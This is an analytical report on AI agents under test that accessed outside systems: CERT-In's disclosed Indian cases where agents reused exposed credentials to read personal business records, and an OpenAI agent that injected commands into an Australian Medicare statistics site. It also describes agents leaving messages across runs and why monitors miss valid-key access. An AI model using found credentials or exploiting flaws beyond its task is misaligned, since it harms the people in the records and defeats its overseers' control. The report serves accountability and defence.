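CERT-In reported that agents in the disclosed cases were "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations". "Re-deriving" probably means that they worked out the credential afresh from the exposed material each time, perhaps by combining settings from more than one place. An agent normally starts a new test run with no memory of earlier ones, although some of OpenAI's and AISI's agents got round this by leaving messages or accounts for others to use. If agents worked out the same credential independently in at least two operations, the first discovery was probably not a fluke, and other agents or people could have made it too.

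The reuse also implies that the credential stayed valid from the first operation to the last, though CERT-In gave no dates and did not discuss this. The operations may have run at the same time, as test runs often do, so the key may have needed to work for only a few hours. If they were weeks apart, the provider had time to notice what its agent had done and warn the owner before another agent did the same. The owner could also have revoked the key, but had not noticed that anyone was using it.

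### The advisory's wider list of weaknesses

After describing the incidents, CERT-In gave a longer list of weaknesses that it said applied "across all AI agent driven incidents observed recently". The list therefore combines weaknesses from the disclosed cases and the criminal campaign. The table shows the list as The Hacker News reported it and compares it with the three openings that CERT-In named for the disclosed cases.

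| Weakness | What it means | Named for the disclosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in source code, repository history, configuration files, users' apps and web pages | Outsiders can read a working key | Yes, in configuration and public repositories |
| Cloud roles with broad access | Ordinary or anonymous users can read or change data | Yes |
| Old, unused and test APIs | An API is an entry point for other programs; a forgotten one may still lead to real data | No |
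| Payment keys in plain text | Anyone who opens the file can read a key to a payment system | No |
| Exposed management interfaces | Anyone on the internet can reach the controls meant for administrators | No |
| Unpatched middleware | Software that connects applications still has known flaws | No |
| Weak credentials or no multi-factor authentication | An intruder can guess a password, or needs nothing besides the password | No |

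A "no" in the last column does not rule an item out, because CERT-In described the disclosed cases in a few sentences and may have left things out. But it would be wrong to write that the test agents exploited unpatched software, because nothing public supports it. The difference between exploiting a flaw and using a found key matters for judging the agents' conduct, since an exploit makes software do something its owner never set it up to do, while a found key opens a login that is working as intended.

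Some items on the list fit the criminals better, because they wanted money and payment keys are an obvious way to get it. On 9 October CERT-In had warned of thieves who used stolen credentials to send transfer instructions directly to payment systems, though it has not connected those thefts with the campaign in the advisory. In an advisory of 20 November, CERT-In listed "credential attacks" among the techniques of intruders using AI hacking tools. So even the first item on the list, which certainly applies to the disclosed cases, may partly reflect other incidents.

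### How far "conventional" is right

CERT-In called the underlying weaknesses conventional, and earlier evidence supports this. Toyota's keys became public in 2017, years before AI agents could have used them. People were also downloading exposed files before agents were common. *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific region's internet address registry, describes an experiment in which researchers left decoy files in open cloud storage. Attempts to download files came from more than 700 network addresses. The most popular file, downloaded 160 times, was a fake list of clients with home addresses and social security numbers. Visitors also uploaded 206 files, only two of which were warnings to the owner that the storage was public.

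The agents in India therefore needed no rare skill to get in, at least through the openings that CERT-In named. A model that does badly on tests of advanced hacking could still use a password it came across in a file.

An agent can do this work quickly and persistently on many systems at once. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) describes how Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security company ControlPlane, used two of Anthropic's Claude models to look for problems in code that British public bodies had published. ControlPlane scanned 349 codebases from 33 organisations and found problems in two-thirds of them. One was a login credential that the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency, had left on GitHub for 18 months. It still worked, and it gave access to all of the agency's document-sharing sites.

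Automated scanners for leaked keys have existed for years, but they mostly recognise a key by its shape, which produces many false alarms. Demir and colleagues found their 1,748 working keys among about two million candidates. According to GitGuardian, about 46% of critical secrets have no ready-made test of whether they work, so someone has to judge them from context, such as where they appear and what uses them. An AI agent can read that context, which until recently took a person's time. The owner of an obscure project therefore has much less reason than before to hope that nobody will read through its old versions.

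Persistence also matters. Few people would keep trying in a routine test for as long as Claude Opus 4.7 did before it strayed to a real company.

However, most of this evidence comes from outside India. CERT-In was describing the criminal campaign when it wrote that agents had cut the time an attack takes from days to a few hours. It did not say how quickly the test agents worked or how many systems they tried, and the agents may have come across the keys while looking for something else. "Conventional" fairly describes the weaknesses, but the word could mislead an organisation into thinking that they pose the same risk as they did a few years ago.

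### Who is responsible for the access

An organisation that publishes a working key to its customers' records has been careless with other people's data, though some are more careless than others. Demir and colleagues received 53 replies acknowledging their warnings, and in 39 of them the owners had not known of the exposure. Around 14 respondents had known, including a developer who had scrambled a key so that security scanners would not flag it. Others blamed tight budgets, deadlines or inexperienced staff. These problems are common in small firms, but they leave customers' records just as exposed.

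Finding a working key does not give an agent the owner's permission to use it, however carelessly the owner published it. Some keys are public on purpose. One company in the study publishes a key that can only add entries to a single stream of data, and it accepts the risk of junk entries. An agent that found such a key could reasonably think it was allowed to use it. It could not reasonably think so once the key opened confidential business records, as happened in India. Publication is also weak evidence of what an owner wanted, since several owners who defended their keys as safe turned out not to know how much access the keys gave.

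The researchers had faced the same choice as the agents, with far more keys. To check whether each key worked, they sent a harmless request that required a login but exposed no sensitive data, and then they emailed the owners. The agents in India went on to read the records. Whoever ran the test is responsible for that, since an agent cannot answer for itself, and the owner's negligence does not reduce that responsibility. Whether the access was also an offence depends on Indian law. The people named in the records had neither published a key nor launched an agent, and they have a fair complaint against both the key's owner and whoever ran the test.

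## Why the organisations did not notice

CERT-In reported that none of the Indian organisations in the disclosed cases detected the AI agents, but it did not explain why. The most likely reason is that the agents used working credentials or open permissions and only read records, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary business activity with most security software. Other kinds of intrusion also often go unnoticed for months, in India and elsewhere. The finding is limited evidence about Indian organisations' security in general, because CERT-In knows only of the cases that model providers found and reported.

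### "None", "most" and "could not"

In its paragraph on the disclosed cases, CERT-In wrote that "None of the affected organizations detected the access". At the top of the advisory, it wrote that they "could not detect" it on their own. The second claim is stronger because it is about the organisations' ability to detect the access, and CERT-In did not support it with any information about their security tools or staff.

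Business Standard's summary line wrongly changed "none" to "most". The body of the story repeats the error and attributes the claim to CERT-In. The same reporter made the error again eight days later in *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026). Readers of either story would conclude that a few organisations had caught the agents, but CERT-In mentioned none that had. "Most" might be true of both categories of incident together, since some victims of the criminal campaign tried to fix their systems and so must have known about the attacks, but CERT-In gave no combined figure.

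Pereira (2026) wrote in *Black October Gets Worse* that the agents' actions led to "data exfiltration", which means taking data out of a system. CERT-In reported only reading in the disclosed cases. Reading and exfiltration overlap, because an agent's model has to receive a record's text to read it, but exfiltration usually suggests copying in quantity, which an organisation is much more likely to notice.

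### How intrusion detection works

Some security software looks for signatures, which are known marks of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious program or a string of text that exploits a particular flaw. This takes little computing power and is fairly accurate, but it only finds attacks that somebody has already seen and described. When an agent logs in with a working key and requests data, both the login and the request are normal, so there is no signature to match.

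Other software learns what each account normally does and raises an alarm when the account does something different, such as downloading a hundred times more than usual. This works best for people's accounts, because people have working hours and habits. A program may run all night and read thousands of records a day, so an agent using the program's key could read several hundred more without standing out. If a cloud role is open to anonymous visitors, the software has no account history to compare their activity with.

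The remaining method is to review logs, the records that systems keep of their own activity. Logs can reveal an intrusion that raised no alarm at the time, but only if the system recorded the right events. Cloud services often log changes to a system automatically but do not log individual reads unless the customer turns this on, because read logs are large and cost money to store. An organisation may therefore have a record of who created a database but not of who read it.

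Many organisations also run endpoint detection and response, software that monitors laptops and servers for suspicious programs. CERT-In recommended it, among other defences, in a blueprint in May, according to the Indian law firm JSA (2026). The software would do little against an agent that queries a cloud database from a testing company's computer, because the agent never runs a program on the victim's machines.

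*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes human intruders who stayed hidden for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials instead of custom malware to blend in with administrators' work. Nothing public suggests that the agents in India were trying to hide, but their credentials would have disguised them just as well.

### Why reading leaves fewer signs

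Reading a few hundred records leaves them in place and has none of the effects that can expose other intrusions. Altering records creates errors that a customer or clerk may eventually notice, and encrypting them stops the business from working. Copying a whole database can cause a jump in network traffic, and sometimes in the cloud bill.

Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim about the attack. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 44% of victims first heard of the attack from the attacker, and 41% found it themselves. An agent under test does not demand a ransom, so the organisations in the disclosed cases never got such a notice.

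### How false alarms hide real ones

Even a good detector can produce too many false alarms for a small team, because so little of the traffic comes from intruders. In an invented example, an organisation's systems handle 10 million requests a day, 400 of them from an agent. The detector flags 90% of the agent's requests and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest, which produces 360 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

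The detector catches 360 of the agent's 400 requests. It also flags 0.01% of the other 9,999,600 requests, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Nearly three-quarters of that day's roughly 1,360 alarms are therefore false.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 1,360 of them take 113 hours, a day's work for 14 people. A team of three could check about a fifth of them. On days with no agent, the team would still get 1,000 alarms, all false. After a few months, many teams would make the detector less sensitive or stop reading most of what it flags.

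One real alarm in four would still be a good ratio if the team could recognise the real ones. A random sample of 20 alarms would almost certainly include at least one of the agent's. But that alarm would show a valid key reading a record it is allowed to read, and a tired analyst could easily dismiss it. The assumed 90% is also high for an intruder with a valid key. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

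| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 360 | 1,000 | About 1 in 4 |
| The detector catches 10% of the agent's requests | 40 | 1,000 | About 1 in 26 |
| The agent makes only 40 requests | 36 | 1,000 | About 1 in 29 |
| Both of these changes | 4 | 1,000 | About 1 in 250 |
| As in the first row, but with a false alarm rate of 0.001% | 360 | 100 | About 3 in 4 |

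A team can improve its chances by grouping the alarms instead of checking them one by one. In the first row, all 360 real alarms might involve the same key, while the false ones are scattered over many accounts. Grouping the alarms by key could then put the agent's activity at the top of the list. Mandiant recommends this approach, which involves reviewing related events together and ranking accounts to find unusual ones. Grouping helps much less in the fourth row, where the agent sets off only four alarms.

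### How long intrusions usually go unnoticed

Victims often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations worldwide, outsiders told 34% of victims and the attackers told 14%. The other 52% first found signs of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% the year before.

The median intrusion in those cases went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Espionage is the better comparison for the disclosed cases because it also mostly involves reading information without disturbing it. However, spies probably take more trouble to hide than a test agent would.

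The times for India are longer. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) puts the average time to identify a breach at 175 days even for Indian organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, and at 236 days for those that used neither. Only 32% of the Indian organisations used them extensively. IBM sells such tools, and the comparison doesn't prove that they caused the difference, since organisations that can afford them can probably also afford more security staff.

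IBM's other totals include the time needed to contain a breach as well as to find it. The Indian average was 263 days in 2025, 15 fewer than in 2024, according to NDTV's *India Data Breach Costs Reach New Record Level Of 22 Crores* (2025). The global average was 247 days in 2026, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The Indian organisations with extensive automation took slightly longer than that, at 256 days in 2026. India may be somewhat slower than the rest of the world, but detection is slow elsewhere too.

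Mandiant's figure of 14 days and IBM's of 175 or more differ partly because Mandiant reports a median, the middle case, while IBM reports averages, which a few very long intrusions can pull up. For example, five intrusions lasting 5, 10, 14, 30 and 900 days have a median of 14 and an average of 192. The samples also differ, since Mandiant counts targeted attacks that it investigated, while the Ponemon Institute, which did IBM's research, studied breaches at 602 organisations around the world. Both leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. The disclosed cases might well have gone undiscovered if the providers had not checked their own records.

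IBM's announcement on India has no figures on who discovered the breaches, so it can't show whether Indian organisations depend on outsiders to find breaches more than organisations elsewhere do.

### What "none detected" can prove

None of the organisations in the disclosed cases noticed the intrusion, but this does not show how often Indian organisations detect agents, because the cases are not a random sample of such intrusions. An organisation that spotted a strange login and cancelled the key within minutes might have stopped the agent before it read anything, leaving the provider with little to report. Another might have noticed later and told CERT-In about an unknown intruder, and the incident could then have come to light through the agency's forensic analysis instead of through the provider.

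The absence of any organisation that noticed the agents is still some evidence that organisations do not usually notice this kind of access. The providers found these cases in their own records, whether or not the victims had noticed anything, so if organisations usually noticed, the disclosures should have included a few that did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of organisations, which CERT-In withheld. If each had an even chance of noticing, independently of the others, two organisations would both miss the agents one time in four, which would be unremarkable. Ten would all miss them about once in a thousand times, so ten misses would be strong evidence that the chance was much lower than even.

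Some of the organisations might have found the access eventually. "None" means that no organisation had found it by the time a provider reported it. If an agent entered in July and the provider wrote to CERT-In in September, the victim had had about two months to notice, well short of the average that IBM reports for India.

CERT-In also did not explain how it knew that the organisations had not noticed the access. It may have asked them, or it may have inferred this from the lack of reports. If it relied on the lack of reports, it could not have distinguished an organisation that missed the access from one that noticed and kept quiet. CERT-In has not said whether it told the victims about the access, and it could hardly have asked them without doing so.

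Victims can detect agents under test, as Hugging Face did in July when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes how the company caught the intrusion after it had reached some internal databases and service credentials. Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort important signals from routine ones, and according to SecurityBrief UK, it raised the alarm by connecting several of these signals. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the intruders had touched.

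Hugging Face probably had more to notice than the Indian organisations did, since hundreds of agents attacked it over several days. It is also a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring, which a typical wholesaler or clinic does not have. Even so, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggests that serious alarms had not always reached staff promptly, since it says that they now do so within minutes on any day of the week.

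### What security companies said about visibility

Business Standard asked four executives about the advisory. Three work for companies that sell security products, and the fourth, Atul Arya, runs Blackstraw, which sells digital services. All four therefore have some commercial interest in the subject, and none said they had investigated the disclosed cases.

Access through a leaked credential or an unnecessary permission often raises no alarm. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis overstates this when he says that such access makes an intrusion "invisible to any security measures". The access can appear in a log, if the organisation keeps one, and some alarms are designed to detect it.

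Ganesh Iyer of Trellix more usefully advised companies buying AI-powered defences to ask for concrete evidence that the product can identify the misuse of a valid credential and follow activity across systems in real time. Trellix would have to pass the same test. A buyer could run it cheaply by using one of its own keys from an unfamiliar computer to read some harmless records, then seeing whether anyone contacts it about the activity.

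Sunil Sharma of Sophos recommended treating every AI agent as a separate identity, keeping logs and rehearsing for an incident at 2 am. Arya wanted a person to approve any consequential or irreversible step by an agent. Both were talking largely about agents that a company runs itself. The agents in the disclosed cases belonged to somebody else, so Arya's rule could not have helped the organisations. Sharma's advice on logs could have helped, as could separate identities if companies also gave them to ordinary programs, because misuse of a key is easier to spot when only one program uses it.

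### What would have revealed the access

A log of who read which records would have been the most useful evidence, both for detecting the access and for responding to it. An organisation that learns from CERT-In that an agent read its files needs to know whose details were in them. Without that log, it has to rely on the provider's account or assume that the agent read everything the key could open. Mandiant warns that companies with gaps in their logs may have to disclose the worst case.

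Organisations also have to keep their logs long enough. Mandiant calls 90 days a standard retention period but considers it too short, because intrusions using one stealthy tool lasted 393 days on average. An Indian organisation that kept logs for 90 days and heard in mid-October about access in June would no longer have the logs from June.

An alert on credentials used from new places could have warned the organisations sooner. If an invoicing program always connects from the same server in Mumbai, a connection with its key from a data centre abroad is suspicious even when the key is valid. Such an alert is simple to set up for a program that stays in one place but harder for one that moves between a cloud company's machines, and it would not detect anyone reading data that is open to visitors without a key.

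Decoy credentials avoid most false alarms. An organisation creates a key that opens nothing of value, leaves it in a configuration file or code repository, and sets an alarm for anyone who tries it. No real program uses the key, so nearly every alarm means that someone has been reading the organisation's files and trying the keys in them. The decoy files that researchers left in open cloud storage, in the experiment on APNIC's blog, worked the same way. A small team could manage a handful of these alarms a year, though some would come from security researchers checking whether leaked keys work.

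A decoy key only helps if the intruder tries it, and an agent that reached its goal with the real key would have no reason to try another. In the disclosed cases, agents in separate operations worked out the same exposed credential, so a decoy in a different file might have caught none of them. Organisations would do better to place decoys beside the settings their real programs use, where an agent looking for a way in would probably find both.

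In its May blueprint, CERT-In (2026) had already told organisations that they could no longer rely only on periodic checks and reacting to attacks. It described how long weak credentials stay discoverable as a critical risk. An organisation that searches its own public code and web pages for working keys can find them before an agent does, without needing an alarm.

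## How AI companies told India, and how Australia learned of a similar case

CERT-In has said very little about how AI companies found and reported the disclosed cases. Much more is public about a similar case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics website in June 2026 and the company reported it 83 days later by emailing a public inbox. The Australian government named both OpenAI and the website, and less than two weeks later an OpenAI executive answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry. CERT-In named no one, even though the agents in India read personal data and the agent in the Australian case apparently did not.

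### What has to happen before a government hears

A provider can only report an intrusion if it still has a record of the run. A company that deleted its test logs after a month would have had no logs of a June run to review in August.

Somebody then has to search the records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can read that many, so software must have done most of the sorting. If it flagged only one run in a million, people would still have had thousands to check, some probably very long. A stricter filter would have left fewer runs to check but missed more intrusions.

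Whether an agent's activity looks suspicious depends on its task. Anthropic meant its hacking exercises to be offline, so any contact with an outside system was a warning sign. The agent that entered the Medicare website was looking up public spending, so a government statistics page would have seemed innocent in a list of the sites it visited. To find the intrusion, a reviewer or a program had to examine what the agent sent to the site and what came back.

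The provider also has to work out whose system it was. This is easy for a website with a government address. A database in a commercial cloud may have an address that shows only the cloud company's name, and its location may not help, since companies can rent storage in other countries. The records the agent read, or the public file where it found the key, may name the owner. If they don't, the provider could learn more by using the key again, but that would be a second intrusion. A provider that never identifies the owner can't warn it and may not realise that it should inform India.

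Finally, the provider has to choose whom to tell. The owner can cancel a key within minutes but may ignore an email from a stranger. A national agency such as CERT-In is harder to ignore and can compare reports from several companies, but it must then pass the warning to the owner. In either case, the message can sit unread in an inbox or reach someone who mistakes it for a routine bug report.

For India, only the last step of this process is on record, in CERT-In's brief mention of voluntary disclosures after internal reviews. The earlier steps must have happened too, because a provider could hardly have reported an Indian organisation's system without a record of the run and some idea of who owned the system. CERT-In did not say how long any of this took, or whether the providers also wrote to the organisations. Some cases probably did not get through every step, so those reported to CERT-In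 are best treated as a minimum.

OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old runs after the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Indian disclosures may have come from those searches. The dates are consistent with this, but they don't prove that either company wrote to CERT-In.

### How the agent got into the Medicare website

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for it, runs a website where anyone can look up statistics such as Medicare spending. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

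The agent first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, it turned to the Medicare website. (It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date some reports give.)

A website like this normally treats a visitor's choices as values to look up in a table. The agent found that it could put instructions into a request and the server would carry them out. The agent needed no account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file on the server, and read it back. Creating a harmless file is a common way to check that a break-in has worked.

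The Medicare agent's intrusion was more aggressive than anything CERT-In described in the disclosed cases, because the agent exploited a software flaw and made a slight change on the server. It was only trying to get a figure that it couldn't find in the published tables.

Two other intrusions that OpenAI disclosed in Australia are closer to the Indian cases. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model found login credentials embedded in a public crime map and used them to retrieve system settings and logs. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed key to download survey totals. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around the access controls, but what they downloaded seems to have been public already. OpenAI said its models had taken no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies.

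The accounts of the Medicare case conflict on whether the agent accessed login credentials. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had done so. Less than three weeks later, Stanciuc reported, in a story on the company's apology, that the agent had stolen login credentials. OpenAI may have found more in its records by then, or the news story may be wrong. This matters because Services Australia would have to replace any password that the agent had read, and the email gave it no reason to.

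### Three months from intrusion to announcement

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion 97 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. The government then took 14 days to tell the public.

OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The five-paragraph email was signed "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. The email explained that a model had used the flaw, but "vulnerability" usually means a weakness that somebody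 has spotted, so a company that has already been inside the server should say so first.

Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff did not see the email until 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing whether the flaw was real after the weekend, and on 15 September they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email. The Guardian reported that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered a briefing.

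OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It knew about the flaw for at least 29 days while the server's owner was apparently unaware of it. Although a full account takes time and an early one may be wrong, a single sentence about the flaw in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start repairing the server, without knowing why the agent had acted as it did. Staff could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, so anyone else who discovered it over the summer could have used it too.

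OpenAI told the other agencies on different dates: the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. The institute was the last to be told, although it was the agent's first target in the Medicare run. OpenAI may have thought the case less urgent because the agents seemed to have downloaded only public material. Even so, an organisation would want to know that someone had tried to get past its controls.

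Most of this detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on 23 November in response to a request by Fatima Payman, an Australian senator. In them, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. OpenAI's delay was longer and harder to excuse, but the Australian government also had an interest in controlling when the news came out.

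### The government's statement and OpenAI's apology

Albanese made the announcement on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. In the official transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a government website and accessed public and non-public files. He said investigators did not believe it had accessed personal information "at this stage" and had no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. A forensic investigation was looking for other affected systems.

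The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called OpenAI's delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", because the information consisted of aggregated statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he also said the system had not been compromised in any way. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, because a server that carries out a stranger's instructions and stores the stranger's file has been compromised, whatever the value of the data on it. Albanese's narrower statement about the wider network fits the evidence better.

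Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September, and said Altman had not mentioned the incident. It is unclear from reports of the meeting whether Altman knew about it then.

OpenAI apologised four days after the announcement, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. The company admitted that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have handled its response better. It named all four agencies for the first time. It also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, who are due to propose better rules for reporting such cases and ways to secure government systems before the end of 2026. Australian governments and businesses will receive credits from a $1 billion OpenAI fund for cyber defence.

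The credits may be useful, but they also introduce customers to OpenAI's products. The taskforce is more relevant to what went wrong. Its value will depend on whether OpenAI adopts proposals it finds inconvenient, such as a short deadline for notifying a system's owner.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before the parliamentary committee on AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that he conceded the company had botched its handling of the incident. Altman did not attend, and Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) saw his absence as sparing the company some of the attention. Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat, and the company promised changes, including reporting incidents immediately.

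Des Viranna, of the Australian firm Altis Consulting, complained in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* that these commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had apologised and set out changes in writing eight days before the hearing, though only after the prime minister had made the matter public.

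The Australian government set up its own taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether the law was adequate for AI agents. Government agencies also carried out a rapid review. By 10 November, the government was planning to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

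### India and Australia side by side

The two governments published very different amounts of information, as the table shows. The Indian column is based on CERT-In's advisory and covers only the disclosed cases.

| | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | CERT-In withheld the names | OpenAI |
| Organisations affected | CERT-In withheld the names and sectors | Services Australia, the Victorian Department of Health, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
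| Date of the intrusions | Not public | June 2026 |
| Time before the provider told anyone | Not public | 83 days for the Medicare website |
| What the agents read | Business records, including personal data and confidential material | Statistics, internal files, settings and logs; no records about individuals, according to OpenAI |
| Whether the organisations know | CERT-In did not say | Yes; OpenAI told all four |
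| Apology or remedy from the provider | None in the advisory | A public apology, a taskforce and credits for cyber defence |
| Government response | A public warning with a list of fixes | An investigation, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a regulator |

Australia reacted much more strongly than India, although by the official accounts the Indian cases were worse for the people in the records. Nobody has shown that the agents in Australia read a single person's details. The size of the response had little to do with how sensitive the data was. One reason for Australia's stronger reaction is surely that the victims were government agencies, including one whose name almost every Australian knows. Another is that parliament knew which company to summon.

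The Australian case also shows how much a short official summary can leave out. Albanese could truthfully have said only that a provider had voluntarily disclosed an intrusion after an internal review. Australians would not have learned from that statement that OpenAI had waited a month, or that it had sent its notice to a tip-off inbox. CERT-In's summary of the Indian cases gives roughly that level of detail, so readers can't tell from it whether the providers there behaved better or worse than OpenAI did in Australia.

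In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also published an account of agents under test acting against outsiders. The institute had run the test itself, so it was reporting its own mistake. It could describe the prompts, the number of runs and the agents' actions from its own records, whereas CERT-In and Services Australia had to ask a company for such records.

### Whether CERT-In should name the companies

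The Indian newspaper The Hindu has criticised CERT-In for its silence and argued that the agency should name those responsible. In the disclosed cases, those would primarily be the companies whose models entered the systems. Naming the organisations that left their keys exposed involves different arguments.

Australia's experience offers some support for naming providers. Within two weeks of Albanese's announcement, OpenAI had published its own account, identified three more agencies and sent an executive to answer questions. It might have published an account anyway, as ministers' staff evidently feared, but it seems very unlikely that the hearing would have taken place if the government had referred only to "an AI model provider".

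Naming a company also lets people check the story. Readers can see that accounts conflict over whether the Medicare agent took credentials only because OpenAI's email and reports of its later apology are both public. In India, they have nothing to check CERT-In's summary against. Neither journalists nor the people whose personal data an agent read can ask an unnamed company whether it still holds that data.

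The main argument for confidentiality is that if naming providers led them to stop reporting, CERT-In could lose its only source of information about this kind of intrusion. Naming would also be unfair, because a company that searches its records carefully and reports what it finds would get bad publicity, while a competitor that never looked would seem to have a clean record.

This argument depends on how companies react to being named, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their agents' intrusions under their own names, so publicity alone has not silenced them. OpenAI promised to report faster after the uproar in Australia, but a company facing a parliamentary committee has every reason to promise that. More worryingly, providers might keep reporting what they find but search less thoroughly. Outsiders would then see fewer reports and could easily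 conclude that the agents had improved.

The dates of the Indian disclosures would help show whether the risk of being named deters providers from reporting. CERT-In published the advisory three weeks after Albanese named OpenAI. If some providers wrote to CERT-In during those three weeks, they did so after seeing what had happened to OpenAI. That would weaken the case for secrecy, though they might have expected India to be more discreet. If all the disclosures came earlier, they are not evidence about the effect of being named. CERT-In could publish the dates without identifying anyone.

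The argument also assumes that reporting remains voluntary. If the law required providers to report intrusions and penalised hiding them, a provider would have less freedom to stop reporting them. It could still avoid discovering intrusions, unless the law also required it to keep records and search them.

Protecting victims is a good reason to withhold their names, but only while their keys are still exposed. CERT-In could reconsider after confirming that the owner had replaced the key and closed any other openings. In the Australian case, Services Australia had confirmed the flaw and begun repairs more than a week before Albanese named the website.

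Protecting the victim's identity is a poor reason to withhold a provider's name. A provider's agents may contact a great many systems around the world, so knowing which company ran the test would barely help a thief find one small Indian business among them. The name could reveal the victim, however, if the provider were known to have worked with only a few Indian organisations.

A private company may also fear losing customers if its name becomes public, which is a legitimate concern, particularly for a small firm that made a common mistake. But some of those customers may be the people whose records the agent read, and their claim to that information is stronger than the firm's claim to withhold it. The firm can tell them privately, but only if someone has told the firm. CERT-In could reasonably omit a victim's name from a public document, but it would be much harder to justify not informing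 the victim.

Unfinished inquiries could also justify some delay, because a government that relies on early accounts may accuse a company of something it didn't do. The providers reported themselves, so that risk is lower than usual here. Albanese named OpenAI while investigators were still at work, and said which findings were provisional. CERT-In could do the same. Its account of the disclosed cases doesn't mention a continuing inquiry, and if there is one, the case for waiting depends on whether it has an end date.

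These arguments justify keeping victims' names private until their systems are safe, and perhaps for longer if the people affected have been told. They are much weaker reasons to keep the providers anonymous indefinitely. The case for the providers' anonymity would be stronger if CERT-In had promised confidentiality in exchange for the reports, because breaking that promise would harm future reporting more than a clear policy of naming companies from now on. CERT-In does not say in the advisory whether it made such a promise.

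## The separate criminal campaign using open-source AI agents

CERT-In discovered the criminal campaign through its own threat hunting. The attackers were using free AI hacking tools, designed for security testing, against Indian organisations for money. The agency reported that these tools had shortened attacks from days to a few hours, and that the attackers soon returned to victims whose repairs were incomplete. It published no data to support these claims, though Google and Anthropic have described largely automated attacks elsewhere. Six days before the advisory, CERT-In had warned of thefts from Indian lenders and payment firms. Those thefts may be part of the same campaign, but the agency does not appear to have said so.

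### Tools made for security testers

Many companies pay specialists to try to break into their systems, a service called penetration testing. The owner and the tester agree beforehand which systems may be tested. The tester looks for weaknesses, checks that they are real and reports them to the owner, who fixes them. This is slow, skilled work, so small organisations often can't afford much of it.

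The campaign used what CERT-In called "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". These typically connect an AI model to the programs that testers already use, divide the job among several agents and let them share what they find. Publishing such a framework as open source can help a clinic with no security staff test itself more cheaply, and it lets outsiders inspect and improve the code. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* lists automated testing among promising defensive tools, and argues that governments and philanthropists should fund tools for poorly resourced defenders because the market probably won't.

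A thief looking for money to steal wants much the same information as a tester preparing a report, such as which systems are reachable and which weaknesses would let somebody in. The owner's permission is an agreement between people, and the software cannot establish that it exists. A developer could make users confirm that they have it, but anyone with the source code can delete that step.

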